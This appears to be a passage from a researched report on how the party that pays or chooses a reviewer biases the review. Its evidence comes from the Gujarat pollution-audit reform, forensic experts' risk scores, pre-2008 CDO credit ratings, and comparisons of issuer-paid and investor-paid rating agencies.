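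Duflo and colleagues also mention some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in this market. But this incentive didn't stop auditors in Gujarat from hiding most violations.

### From experiment to regulation

Gujarat adopted much of the design in 2015. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that new guidelines required random assignment and a second check of auditors' work. Software now assigns auditors to plants, and neither auditors nor officials can influence the assignments. Plants still pay for their audits, but the price is fixed and they can't choose the auditor.

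J-PAL's case study gives no figures for auditors' accuracy under the statewide scheme. Adoption is good evidence that a government can run such a system, but not that the gains lasted. Duflo and colleagues measured results over only two years, and they warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. Gujarat may also have been an unusually good place to try the reform, since 3ie points to its unique history of courts monitoring industrial pollution.

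India has since required random assignment of registered auditors to projects in its national Environment Audit Rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025), which leave the audit fee to later guidelines. But the rules also list among an auditor's duties audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", the party under review. Unless guidelines reconcile the two provisions, project proponents may keep some power to choose their auditors. Law and Other Things' legal commentary *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues more generally that gaps in transparency and in the allocation of authority could undermine auditors' credibility.

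### Experts who know which side hired them

An auditor who reports a reading without taking it knows that the report is false, but experts can also favour a client in good faith. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) looked for this bias among psychologists and psychiatrists who assess offenders for the courts. Real cases can't settle whether it exists, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains, because lawyers seek out experts they expect to support them. If prosecution experts see more danger than defence experts do, the lawyers may simply have chosen experts who already leaned their way.

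The researchers therefore used deception. They paid 108 practising experts to review offenders' files, and randomly led some to believe that the prosecution had retained them and others to believe that the defence had. All 108 scored the same four files, which came from real past cases, according to Big Think. They used two well-researched risk-assessment instruments rather than relying on general impressions.

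Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The differences ranged up to 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference that large means the average prosecution expert scored an offender higher than about 80 percent of defence experts did. The researchers later sent participants their scores so they could see how they compared. Even then, the experts did not see themselves as biased, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*.

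Shopping can't explain this result, because the experts were assigned to sides at random. Catering might explain part of it, since the experts believed the case was real and may have hoped for more work. The experiment compares the two sides only with each other, so it can't show whether one group of experts shifted their opinions or both did. In court, each side can call its own expert, so the two biases may partly offset each other, but a drug company or bond issuer that hires its own reviewer usually faces no opposing expert.

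### Laboratory tests of sincerity and of hiring power

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that affiliation with an interested party easily swayed both people's public statements and their private judgements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. If the bias were only a favour to the client, the private judgements should have been more accurate than the public statements. The researchers conclude that participants believed their own biased assessments. This fits an earlier theory that Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call "moral seduction", in which professionals often do not notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

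Some psychologists go further and argue that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Duflo and colleagues present their reform partly as a test of that claim. The large improvement within the same firms suggests that much of the bias in Gujarat responded to incentives. But the new rules also loosened the tie between auditor and plant, so these psychologists could have expected the improvement too.

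*Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?* (Mayhew and Pike, 2004) came closer to isolating the effect of the power to choose. Mayhew and Pike varied who could hire and fire the auditor in laboratory markets, where they could observe violations of independence directly instead of inferring them from later losses. Moving this power from managers to investors significantly reduced the proportion of violations. Further analysis suggested that fewer violations made the market as a whole better off.

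This somewhat supports taking the choice away from the client, which was not tested separately in the Gujarat experiment and could not have been. It supports letting investors choose in practice more weakly. A large company may have thousands of shareholders, each with little reason to study the candidates, and they may approve whichever auditor the managers suggest.

### When there is no reading to repeat

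J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* says it is reasonable to assume that adapted versions of the Gujarat reforms would produce similar results in other audit markets, but Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. The main difficulty in applying the results elsewhere is that a pollution reading has a true value, which a second person can measure again within days, while many safety judgements have no true value to measure. If one ethics board finds a trial's risks acceptable and another disagrees, the first may have been lenient or the second too strict, and a third opinion may not settle which.

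Most reviews involve both facts that can be checked and judgments about risk. A second laboratory can repeat a toxicity test, and a second reader can check whether a consent form lists the known side effects, but neither can confirm in this way that the remaining risk is worth taking. Back-checks are therefore better at catching invented evidence, the main abuse in Gujarat, than overly generous conclusions drawn from genuine evidence. An accuracy bonus is even harder to apply to these judgments because there is no true value to compare them with. The obvious substitute is to reward reviewers for agreeing with a second opinion, but then they gain by guessing what the other reviewer will say.

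Random assignment and pooled pay can be used without knowing the true value, so they would be easier to apply elsewhere, including in AI release review, but they are also the parts of the Gujarat package with the least separate evidence. In the forensic experiment, experts leaned towards their side even though they had been assigned to it at random. Random assignment stops a client from shopping for a favourable reviewer, but a reviewer who still thinks of the developer or the drug company as "my client" may favour it anyway. It would probably help if the reviewer also took instructions from and reported to someone other than the party under review.

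Murrie and colleagues' method can also detect bias when no one knows the right answer. If reviewers assigned at random to different sides reach different average verdicts on the same files, the assignment must be affecting their verdicts. An experimenter needs about 22 reviewers on each side for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.85 standard deviations at the 5 percent significance level, and about 175 on each side for a difference of 0.3. A large profession could run such a test on itself, but a field with only a few dozen qualified reviewers could reliably detect only a large bias. The test can't show that a particular verdict was wrong, whatever the size of the field.

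## Credit ratings before 2008: statistical studies and internal records

The evidence on rating agencies before 2008 comes from ratings they gave in the ordinary course of business, because nobody randomly assigned agencies to bonds. Researchers have thousands of these ratings and, for some deals, the agency's own calculations. They can compare the ratings with how the bonds performed when the housing market collapsed. Congressional investigators also obtained internal documents.

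The main difficulty is distinguishing inflated ratings, which were higher than the agency's own methods and evidence supported, from ratings the agency believed but got wrong. Investors lose the same money either way, but changing who pays the agency would do much less to prevent honest mistakes.

### How the top ratings failed

A mortgage-backed security is a bond paid from a pool of home loans, and it is usually divided into tranches. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC) explained in its final report that tranches rated below AAA could be hard to sell and that CDOs created new demand for them. A mortgage CDO, built mainly from mortgage-backed securities, pooled these tranches and divided the pool into new ones. In the sample used in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009), the average mortgage CDO held assets rated A−, yet about 80 percent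 of the CDO itself was rated AAA.

*The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) reports that Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches of all kinds between January 2007 and September 2008. Nearly a third of them had been AAA. The average downgrade in 2008 was 5.6 notches, where a notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from AA to AA−. In 2002, a bad year for companies, Moody's downgraded 30 percent of the corporate bonds it rated, but by only 1.8 notches on average.

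Griffin and Tang followed the AAA ratings of 916 CDOs until July 2009. By then only 36.9 percent were still AAA, while 31.2 percent had fallen to CC, near the bottom of the scale, and 3.9 percent were in default. A downgrade shows only that the agency changed its opinion, but financial institutions also suffered losses. By early 2009 they had written down their assets by $520 billion because of the crisis, including $218 billion on mortgage CDOs.

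S&P was still issuing new ratings for mortgage securities when the collapse began, with more than 1,500 in the first week of July 2007, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011). The agencies began mass downgrades the same month. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the subcommittee's staff considered these downgrades, perhaps more than any other single event, "the immediate trigger for the financial crisis".

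### The agency's model and the published rating

Griffin and Tang compared what one rating agency's model supported with what the agency published. Their later work identifies the agency as S&P.

The model starts from the debts in the pool, the chance that each will default, and the likely correlation between defaults. It simulates the pool's losses many times. The agency then finds the loss that the pool should exceed only about as often as an AAA corporate bond defaults. Fitch, for example, set this probability at 0.08 percent over seven years. If the loss at that probability is 30 percent of the pool, the bottom 30 percent of the CDO can absorb it, and the model supports an AAA rating for the other 70 percent.

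On average, S&P's model supported an AAA rating for 63.4 percent of a CDO, but 75.5 percent received one. Griffin and Tang call this 12.1-percentage-point difference the adjustment. In a $1 billion CDO, it amounts to $121 million of securities sold as AAA without the model's support. The adjustment was upward in 84 percent of deals. It was smallest in 2003 and 2004, then grew every year to 18.2 points in 2007.

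An adjustment isn't necessarily improper. The agencies said openly that committees decided ratings and considered factors outside the models, such as the experience of the CDO's manager, insurance on the senior tranche and backup sources of cash. Griffin and Tang measured these three factors and found that they added less than one percentage point to the explained variation in adjustments. The model's own result was by far the best predictor. In the fifth of deals with the lowest model results, the model supported AAA for 42.6 percent of the CDO, and S&P added 26.8 percentage points. In the fifth with the highest results, S&P added almost nothing.

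Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because the adjustment is the published figure minus the model's, so an unusually low model figure produces a large adjustment. But the deals with large adjustments later did worse than the others, which should not have happened if the committee was sensibly correcting deals on which the model had been too harsh. Griffin and Tang's estimates imply that, among CDOs of the same type, ten extra points of adjustment raised the odds of a more severe downgrade by 21 to 38 percent, depending on what else they controlled for.

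Cash-flow simulations somewhat weaken another possible defence of S&P's adjustments, that surplus interest justified them. A CDO may collect more interest than it pays out, and the surplus protects the senior tranche. The model of pool losses leaves this out, but banks simulated it separately. If the surplus justified the adjustments, they should have been larger in deals with more simulated protection to spare. Among the 408 deals for which Griffin and Tang had the results, adjustments were smaller where there was more protection to spare. However, more than half the deals are missing from this test.

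The researchers also found that S&P wasn't applying its published standard for AAA. Only 1.4 percent of the AAA ratings on deals that closed before April 2007 met it, and most of the rest met only the standard for AA. The looser standard added only 2.7 points of AAA. Its use looks more like a systematic choice of inputs than favours to particular clients, because it affected nearly every deal and because for grades of BBB and below S&P applied a stricter standard than the one it published. Griffin and Tang (2012) concluded in the published version of their paper that, with both departures counted, the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating.

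Griffin and Tang, in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared two departments of S&P that used the same model. The ratings department dealt with the banks and assigned the first rating. The surveillance department monitored the CDO afterwards and had no deal to win. In 355 CDOs examined within 180 days of the first rating, surveillance staff assumed on average about 15 percent more correlation between defaults than the ratings department had, and judged the debts in the pool to be a third of a notch worse. The CDOs whose assumed correlation they raised most went on to have the worst downgrades, so the harsher assumptions were also more accurate.

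The surveillance staff had the advantage of reviewing deals later, when the manager had usually finished buying the pool. But the gap remained in deals where the pool was complete, or nearly so, at the first rating. A conflict of interest is therefore the most likely explanation for the gap, though it was not a large part of the ratings failure. The surveillance assumptions raised the loss that an AAA tranche had to withstand by only 1.6 percent of the pool, compared with an average adjustment of 12.1 percent.

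Based on the surveillance figures, about a fifth of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that failed S&P's own test. Griffin and Tang suspect that S&P ignored these warnings. But they checked only that S&P had not downgraded the tranches before the surveillance report, which doesn't show how long it waited to do so afterwards.

### One rating or two

The adjustments suggest that agencies catered to issuers, but issuers shopping among agencies for favorable ratings could also have raised published ratings. If it did, then under the models, securities with one rating should have performed worse than those with two or three.

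Benmelech and Dlugosz tested whether securities with only one rater were downgraded more often, using about 30,000 tranches that mortgage CDOs had bought as assets. Among securities of the same type and year, those with one rater were 6.1 percentage points more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008. Those rated only by S&P were the most likely to have been downgraded. For AAA tranches, the estimated effect of having one rater was 13.8 points, but with a different comparison group it fell to 7.7 and was no longer statistically significant.

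This is evidence of shopping, but shopping of this kind can't explain much of the collapse. Only 6 percent of the tranches had one rater, while 86 percent had two or three. Tranches with one rater made up about 5 percent of all downgraded tranches (238 of 4,938). Without the controls for type and year, the pattern reverses, with downgrade rates of 13 percent for one rater, 16 percent for two and 22 percent for three. Benmelech and Dlugosz suggest that harder-to-assess securities may have needed more raters.

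Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, studied 2,790 CDOs with $1.8 trillion of AAA tranches. Tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P made up 85 percent of that value. When both agencies rated a tranche and either gave it AAA, the other nearly always did too.

Investors demanded about 0.04 to 0.05 percentage points less in annual yield from CDOs that both agencies had rated, which was worth about $1.5 million on an average deal. A rating's fee was about $500,000, so a second rating was a good investment for the bank. But it was a poor guide for the buyer, because CDOs rated by only one of the two agencies had roughly a third of the odds of an "event of default" compared with CDOs rated by both. An event of default is a breach of the deal's terms, such as a missed payment, and unlike a downgrade, it doesn't depend on an agency's opinion.

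The researchers then collected both agencies' assumptions for 716 deals. On the same CDO, the agencies' estimates of the chance of default differed by 30 percent on average, and their estimates of correlation by 57 percent. Running both sets of assumptions through S&P's model produced AAA tranches that differed in size by an average of 6 percent of the deal, yet the two agencies usually approved the same tranche.

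Moody's and S&P adjusted their results towards each other. When Moody's model produced a AAA share ten points higher than S&P's model did, S&P added about seven points to its own result. When S&P's model produced the higher share by ten points, Moody's added about three and a half.

For example, suppose Moody's model supports an AAA rating for 80 percent of a CDO and S&P's for 70 percent. If both agencies keep to their models, the bank can sell 70 percent as AAA with both ratings, or 80 percent with Moody's alone. A bank that shops for ratings will often choose 80 percent, and the missing S&P rating is a warning to investors. If S&P caters to the bank instead, it raises its figure most or all of the way to 80 percent, and no rating is missing.

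Later downgrades support the second account. Larger adjustments at either agency predicted more severe downgrades by that agency. Where S&P had originally assumed more risk than Moody's, it tended to downgrade the CDO further than Moody's did once the crisis came. If S&P had found a good reason to adopt Moody's view, it should have kept that view, but it returned to its original opinion when there was no longer a deal to win. The result comparing the two agencies' downgrades is less secure than the others, because it loses statistical significance without controls for five waves of S&P downgrades.

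Catering is a weaker explanation for another finding, that S&P moved towards Moody's result even when Moody's was stricter and so put no pressure on S&P to be generous. Griffin and colleagues think banks often designed their deals around Moody's model. The final size of the AAA tranche was closer to Moody's result on average, which is consistent with this explanation, but S&P may also have had information of its own that supported a result closer to Moody's.

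The two papers reach different conclusions partly because their samples and tests differ. One covers securities inside mortgage CDOs up to January 2008, before many of the downgrades, and the other covers the CDOs' own tranches up to June 2010. Counting the agencies that rated a deal can reveal shopping only when an agency refuses to go along and its rating disappears. If the agency gives in, the deal has two ratings and looks sound. Both outcomes can occur in the same market, and Benmelech and Dlugosz themselves note that a threat to use only one agency could make both agencies lenient.

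The adjustments are better evidence of catering than the poor record of CDOs with two ratings. Banks may have sought a second rating for their weaker deals or for deals aimed at less careful buyers, and only 11 percent of the CDOs were rated by just one of the two agencies. It is harder to find an innocent reason for an agency to add to its own model's result based on what its rival's model supports.

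### Large issuers and falling standards

If rating agencies cater to issuers, they should favour large ones. According to Griffin and colleagues, *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2012) found that large issuers of mortgage securities received more favourable ratings and that their securities later did worse.

Shopping alone doesn't easily explain this pattern, since small issuers can hide bad ratings too. But large issuers may also have been better at finding and exploiting weaknesses in a rating model, which would produce the same pattern without any favouritism. Investors seem to have recognised at least some of the extra risk, because they demanded higher yields on large issuers' deals. In the CDO market, by contrast, Griffin and colleagues found no sign that yields reflected the agencies' adjustments.

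In *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom*, Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery (2010) found that rating standards for mortgage securities declined between mid-2005 and mid-2007, as Griffin and Tang report, and that the agencies failed to use simple information available to them. The timing fits the prediction that ratings are least accurate in a boom. The reason for this failure is less clear, because an agency may ignore useful information to please a client, to save money, or because its analysts have too many deals to rate.

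### What people inside the agencies said

The Senate subcommittee spent two years on its investigation and based its 635-page report on e-mails, memos and other internal documents. It attributed the inaccurate ratings to several causes, including the drive for market share, pressure from investment banks, inaccurate models and too few resources for rating and surveillance. Only some of these causes involve the client's power over the agency.

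Former Moody's managers described that power to the FCIC, in testimony that Griffin and colleagues quote. Eric Kolchinsky, who had run the team that rated US mortgage CDOs, recalled being able to refuse "just one particularly questionable deal". The banker hired another agency and still got the two AAA ratings he wanted. Gary Witt, another former team head, said that underwriters were more than willing to threaten to drop an agency to get their way. Froeba (2010), a former employee, told the FCIC that Moody's senior management had imposed a "cultural revolution" that corrupted rating analysis. The FCIC's chairman, Phil Angelides, called Moody's "a Triple-A factory" and noted that it had given its top rating to 9,029 mortgage securities in 2006 alone (Inside Mortgage Finance, *Moody's Faulted for Chasing Market Share*, 2010).

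The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined the agencies in 2008 and quoted a message from one employee who thought "the only way to compete" was "a paradigm shift in thinking", according to an earlier draft of Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2012). In the best-known message from the time, an analyst complained that her firm's model missed half of a deal's risk, but said that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

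S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told Congress in October 2008 that the SEC had found no evidence that S&P had compromised its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang thought his claim seemed correct as far as the documents went, since the evidence of mishandling was mainly a few embarrassing e-mails out of more than two million the SEC had examined.

Such messages can show that employees felt pressure to win business and what they believed before they knew the outcome, but not how often analysts gave in. Investigators who search two million e-mails will probably find some damning ones at any large firm, and they have little reason to publish a message in which an analyst refuses a banker's request. To measure how common the problem was, someone would have to draw deals at random, read all the correspondence on each, and count the deals in which analysts gave in.

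The shortage of confessions is also weak evidence that the agencies rated honestly. An analyst who bends a rating to keep a client has good reason not to write it down, and one who is biased without knowing it has nothing to confess. Testimony from former employees is imperfect too, because they know how the ratings turned out and may have a grievance or a reputation to protect. Kolchinsky's account is more useful than most because it describes a specific deal that others could check. It is also an example of forum shopping, in which a bank replaced an agency that wouldn't give it the rating it wanted.

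### Did the models underestimate correlated defaults?

The main rival explanation is that the agencies believed their ratings but badly underestimated how many borrowers would default at once. Benmelech and Dlugosz think this error was one of the main causes of the disaster.

The risk of a senior tranche depends heavily on how correlated defaults are. Suppose a pool has 100 equal loans, each with a 10 percent chance of default, and lenders recover nothing from a loan that defaults. A senior tranche loses money only if more than 20 loans default. If defaults are independent, the chance of this is less than 1 in 1,000.

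Now suppose the chance of default depends on the economy. Four times in five, the economy does well and each loan has a 5 percent chance of default. One time in five, house prices fall and each loan has a 30 percent chance. The average is still 10 percent, but the chance that more than 20 loans default is now almost 20 percent, because it happens nearly every time house prices fall. The risk to the senior tranche is more than 200 times greater.

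In Benmelech and Dlugosz's version of the standard model, the correlation between any two defaults is

Var(p) / [m(1 − m)],

where p is the chance of default, which varies with the economy, and m is its average. Here the variance is 0.01 and m is 0.1, so the correlation is only 0.11. An analyst could easily miss a correlation that small in data from years when house prices were rising.

Mortgage CDOs were especially vulnerable to this mistake. About 70 percent of the average one's assets were home-loan securities, and another 19 percent were tranches of other CDOs, which also held housing debt. Most of the loans dated from 2005 and 2006. Each pool held about 150 securities, but nearly all of them depended on the same housing market, so the pools were less diversified than they looked. Many of the securities were also lower tranches that would fail together if losses on the underlying loans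 went above a certain level. *The Story of the CDO Market Meltdown*, Barnett-Hart's 2009 Harvard thesis on 735 such CDOs, finds that poor housing debt from 2006 and 2007 was the primary cause of their bad performance.

The banks' own losses also suggest genuine error. Citigroup wrote down $34 billion on mortgage CDOs and Merrill Lynch $26 billion. Both had created many CDOs and knew how to analyse them. Individual bankers may have cared more about that year's bonus than about the firm's losses, but it is hard to believe that these firms would have kept so much exposure if their staff had widely known that the AAA ratings were false.

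Still, an agency chooses its model, and a lenient model attracts clients. S&P's model for CDOs of corporate debt once assumed no correlation between companies in different industries. In 2005 analysts at Wachovia, a bank, called this "outdated and implausible" and said it was no surprise that S&P dominated the publicly rated part of that market. Two other experts had warned in 2003 that models of this kind ignored shocks that hit all borrowers together. So some of the agencies' mistakes were foreseeable, and competition for clients may have made them slower to correct the profitable ones.

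Banks could also look for errors in the agencies' models. The agencies gave them free access to the rating software, so they often knew the likely rating before they asked for one. If a model underestimates the risk of one kind of loan, a bank can fill the pool with that kind to make the AAA tranche as large as possible. An error that would be harmless on average across ordinary bonds then affects deal after deal. This can happen even if the agency is honest, and changing who pays for ratings wouldn't stop it as long as banks could still test their deals on the model.

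### How much was due to client payment?

In Griffin and Tang's figures, the types of CDO with the largest adjustments beyond the model did not perform worst, which suggests that these adjustments did not cause most of the failure.

| Main assets in the CDO | Share of CDO rated AAA | Average adjustment | AAA tranches downgraded by mid-2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage and other asset-backed securities | 79.8% | 8.1 points | 78.6% |
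| Tranches of other CDOs | 71.5% | 14.7 points | 63.0% |
| Corporate loans | 72.6% | 16.0 points | 30.0% |
| Corporate bonds | 72.8% | 10.4 points | 24.0% |

CDOs of corporate loans had the largest adjustments and mortgage CDOs the smallest, but loan CDOs had far fewer downgrades. The comparison is rough, because the agencies began downgrading loan CDOs in large numbers only in April 2009, and some of the bond CDOs had already matured. But timing is unlikely to explain differences this large. The worst types were all exposed to housing. Without the adjustments, AAA tranches would have made up about 72 percent of the average mortgage CDO instead of 80 percent. These smaller tranches would have been safer, but the model would have been just as wrong about housing, and many of them would probably have failed anyway.

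The Senate subcommittee found that regulation also contributed, because rules requiring some institutions to hold highly rated assets created pressure for inflated ratings. Those rules explain the demand for high ratings better than the demand for AAA in particular. Benmelech and Dlugosz point out that money market funds could hold any of the top three grades, yet banks created few tranches rated AA+ or AA.

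There is strong evidence that the agencies catered to clients, and this made many CDO ratings higher than the agencies' own analysis supported. Catering probably accounts for less of the losses than the misjudgement of housing risk does, but how much less depends on why the models were so lenient. If the agencies would have made the same assumptions whoever paid them, client payment mainly explains the adjustments and the ratings department's softer assumptions. It explains much more if the agencies kept lenient models because strict ones lost business.

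These studies can't settle that question because Moody's, S&P and Fitch all charged issuers. The studies show how agencies behaved when competing for issuers' fees, but include no ratings of the same CDOs from an agency that investors paid.

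## What happened when the payer, the owner or the number of rivals changed

Corporate bonds allow a comparison that the CDO studies lacked, between ratings paid for by investors and ratings paid for by issuers. Some companies have had both kinds at the same time.

Researchers have two ways to study how the payer affects ratings. They can compare an issuer-paid agency's ratings with an investor-paid agency's ratings of the same companies, but the agencies will also differ in their methods, staff and access to company managers. Or they can follow one agency through a change in how it charges. This keeps most of those other factors constant, but anything else that happened in the same years could also explain a change in ratings.

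The better studies compare an agency that changed with a rival that didn't, before and after the change. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose S&P's ratings rise by 0.3 notches after a change at S&P, while Moody's ratings of the same bonds rise by 0.1. The estimated effect is the difference, 0.2 notches. A recession that moves both agencies' ratings equally doesn't affect this estimate, but another event that affected only S&P would.

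### S&P starts charging issuers

Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P in July 1974, so for about four years only Moody's charged them. Jiang and colleagues compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the gap closed. The rise cut yields by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974.

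Jiang and colleagues found that S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in larger fees or had lower credit quality. Catering to issuers would produce this pattern, whereas a general change in S&P's methods would probably have raised ratings for all bonds.

The study's main limitation is that it covers one switch by one agency. The Securities and Exchange Commission also began designating agencies in 1975, midway through the period, which made ratings more valuable to issuers. That change applied to Moody's as well, so it probably doesn't explain why the gap closed. But the comparison can't show whether the switch took S&P's ratings from accurate to too high or from too low to accurate.

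Bonsall's *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* takes a more favourable view, arguing that an agency under contract to an issuer should learn more from it, including facts that outsiders never see. Bonsall studied both agencies' switches and found that more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher future profits. Where issuer-paid and investor-paid agencies disagreed, the bonds had narrower bid-ask spreads. The spread is the gap between a dealer's buying and selling prices, and it tends to shrink when traders worry less that others know more than they do. Issuer-paid agencies also became more accurate and timely at predicting default, relative to investor-paid ones.

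Some of the evidence for catering also fits Bonsall's account. If an agency gives a company a lower rating because it lacks information, inside information will raise ratings on average, and most for weaker companies, because outsiders are least sure about them. The link to fees is harder to explain this way, although large issuers may have had more inside information to share.

Both studies could be right. An agency with better information can rank companies more accurately even as its ratings become too high overall. Issuer-pays then helps an investor who wants to know which of two bonds is safer. It may hurt a pension fund whose rules let it buy anything rated BBB− or above, because inflated ratings let riskier bonds qualify. Ethics boards resemble the pension fund because they mostly decide whether a study meets a minimum standard.

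### Issuer-paid and investor-paid ratings side by side

A later study, *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013), compares Moody's, which issuers paid, with Rapid Ratings, which subscribers paid, over the same years. Moody's ratings were more stable but slower to identify default risk. They still lagged after the researchers allowed for Moody's policy of avoiding frequent changes. Rapid Ratings also ranked companies by risk more accurately. The comparison can't separate the effect of who paid from the effect of the agencies' different methods.

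Two honest agencies will often disagree, so a higher rating from S&P doesn't by itself indicate a favour to the issuer. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* (Badoer, Demiroglu and James, 2019) therefore compared S&P's ratings with those of Egan-Jones, which used the same scale and grade definitions but charged investors rather than issuers, and checked which companies later defaulted. Among companies with the same S&P rating, those that Egan-Jones rated lower defaulted more often than those on which the agencies agreed, but those that Egan-Jones rated higher did not default significantly less often. Egan-Jones's rating therefore added information about default only when S&P's was the more generous, a pattern that honest disagreement would not normally produce.

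S&P was also more likely to give the higher rating when the company issued bonds often, and so paid S&P more, or when the company's rating was near the border between investment grade and junk. Strobl and Xia compared the same two agencies in 2012 and also concluded that the issuer-pays model inflates corporate ratings.

Badoer and colleagues then looked for a change in S&P's incentives that was unrelated to the companies it rated. They used mergers and closures of stockbroking firms, after which some companies lose analysts who published forecasts about them and outsiders find it harder to spot an inflated rating. After these events, S&P became markedly more likely to rate the affected companies higher than Egan-Jones did, compared with similar companies that had kept their analysts. This is good evidence that outside scrutiny restrains an issuer-paid agency. One of the three researchers,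 James, had worked for S&P as a paid expert in litigation, which if anything makes a finding against S&P more credible.

Bond buyers were only partly deceived. They demanded higher yields when S&P rated a company more generously than Egan-Jones did, and some companies with flattering ratings borrowed from better-informed lenders instead of selling bonds to the public.

A more recent study is less favourable to the investor-pays model. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones with each of three issuer-paid agencies. S&P was both stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones. Fitch was more lenient than Egan-Jones, and its accuracy was similar or lower. Egan-Jones changed its ratings more often and made fewer downgrades of several notches at once, but it also reversed its rating changes more often. Markets reacted more strongly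 when an issuer-paid agency changed a rating than when Egan-Jones did.

This finding and that of Badoer and colleagues can both be true, because an agency with better analysts can be more accurate on average and still go easy on its most valuable clients. But it is hard to argue from this finding that switching to investor-pays would improve ratings in general, because S&P and Fitch are both issuer-paid, and one did better than Egan-Jones while the other did worse.

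### Investors have favourites too

An investor who already owns a bond (a "long" position) may want a high rating more than an accurate one, while an investor who has bet against the company (a "short" position) would prefer a low rating. In January 2013 the Securities and Exchange Commission sanctioned Egan-Jones for false statements in its application for official recognition. Egan-Jones had said it did not know whether its subscribers held long or short positions in particular securities, but its staff knew some clients' holdings, and Sean Egan, the founder and main analyst, learned of a client's position at least three times.

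Three business professors, Tang, Peytcheva and Li, tested whether knowing a client's investment position affects an analyst's ratings, and described their results in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018). Graduate business students acted as rating analysts. Each received a rating model's output for two companies, one safer and one riskier, and learned that an important client of the agency had a long or a short position. The students gave higher ratings when the client would profit from good news and lower ones when it would profit from bad news. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated. The experiment is evidence against treating investor-paid ratings as neutral, although it is a poor guide to the size of the bias among professionals because the students had no career at stake.

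Egan-Jones's actual ratings show some evidence of the same problem. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that the agency tended to upgrade bonds that offered a higher yield. Investors whose rules restrict them to certain grades want such bonds, and an upgrade lets them hold more. Yields also reflect risk, but a high yield normally means more risk, which should make an upgrade less likely.

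### Would ratings improve if issuers stopped paying?

*Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023) presents a stronger challenge to reform. It uses the collapse of the market for subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit, as a test. Banks issued $509 billion of subprime bonds in 2006, $203 billion in the first half of 2007, $27 billion in the second half and almost nothing after that. From mid-2007, S&P therefore had practically no new subprime deals to win. If the prospect of fees had been the whole problem, S&P's ratings of existing subprime bonds should soon have become realistic.

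In April 2008, analysts at the bank UBS expected 292 of the 400 bonds behind a widely followed set of subprime indices to lose principal. S&P had already downgraded many of the 400, but it still rated 96 of the 292 investment grade, including 24 at AAA. In July, UBS named 257 bonds, from a slightly larger group, that it expected to lose everything, and all of them did. On the day of that forecast, S&P still rated 39 of the 257 investment grade. It gave only 36 a CC rating, which Lucas considers the only appropriate one for bonds certain to default.

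Lucas helped to write the UBS research, so this is partly a comparison between S&P's record and Lucas's own. But market prices were consistent with the UBS research. By April 2008, insuring the BBB− bonds in these indices against losses cost 85 to 94 percent of their face value upfront.

S&P may still have had a commercial reason to wait. The same banks still paid it to rate other kinds of debt. Faster downgrades would also have amounted to admitting that the original ratings were wrong, at a time when lawsuits were a real prospect. The US Department of Justice sued S&P in 2013, and S&P settled for $1.5 billion in 2015. Lucas replies that S&P had every reason to get these ratings right to protect its reputation, and concludes that its analysts couldn't do so.

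Even on Lucas's account, payment by clients does harm in the long run. Issuers wanted high ratings, and so did investors, because their regulators relied on ratings. S&P could therefore do well financially for decades without judging credit well, and its skills declined. A new payment rule would not restore them. Lucas would instead make agencies balance their issuer fees with income from research that investors choose to buy, so that poor analysis costs them money. Anyone who changes how reviewers are paid should probably expect the benefits to arrive slowly, and should check separately whether the reviewers are competent.

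### Fitch grows, and so does a different kind of rival

Moody's and S&P dominated the rating of US corporate bonds until Fitch grew into a serious third competitor, partly by taking over smaller agencies. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared industries in which Fitch's share of ratings grew by different amounts. Where it grew more, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings corresponded less closely to bond yields and predicted defaults less well. The models of shopping and catering imply this result, since a third agency gives an issuer another place to get a rating.

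However, Fitch did not grow at random, and it may have won business in industries whose companies were already changing in ways that affected their ratings. In 2015, Bae, Kang and Wang allowed for lasting differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. This weakens the often-cited case that Fitch's entry made its rivals more lenient.

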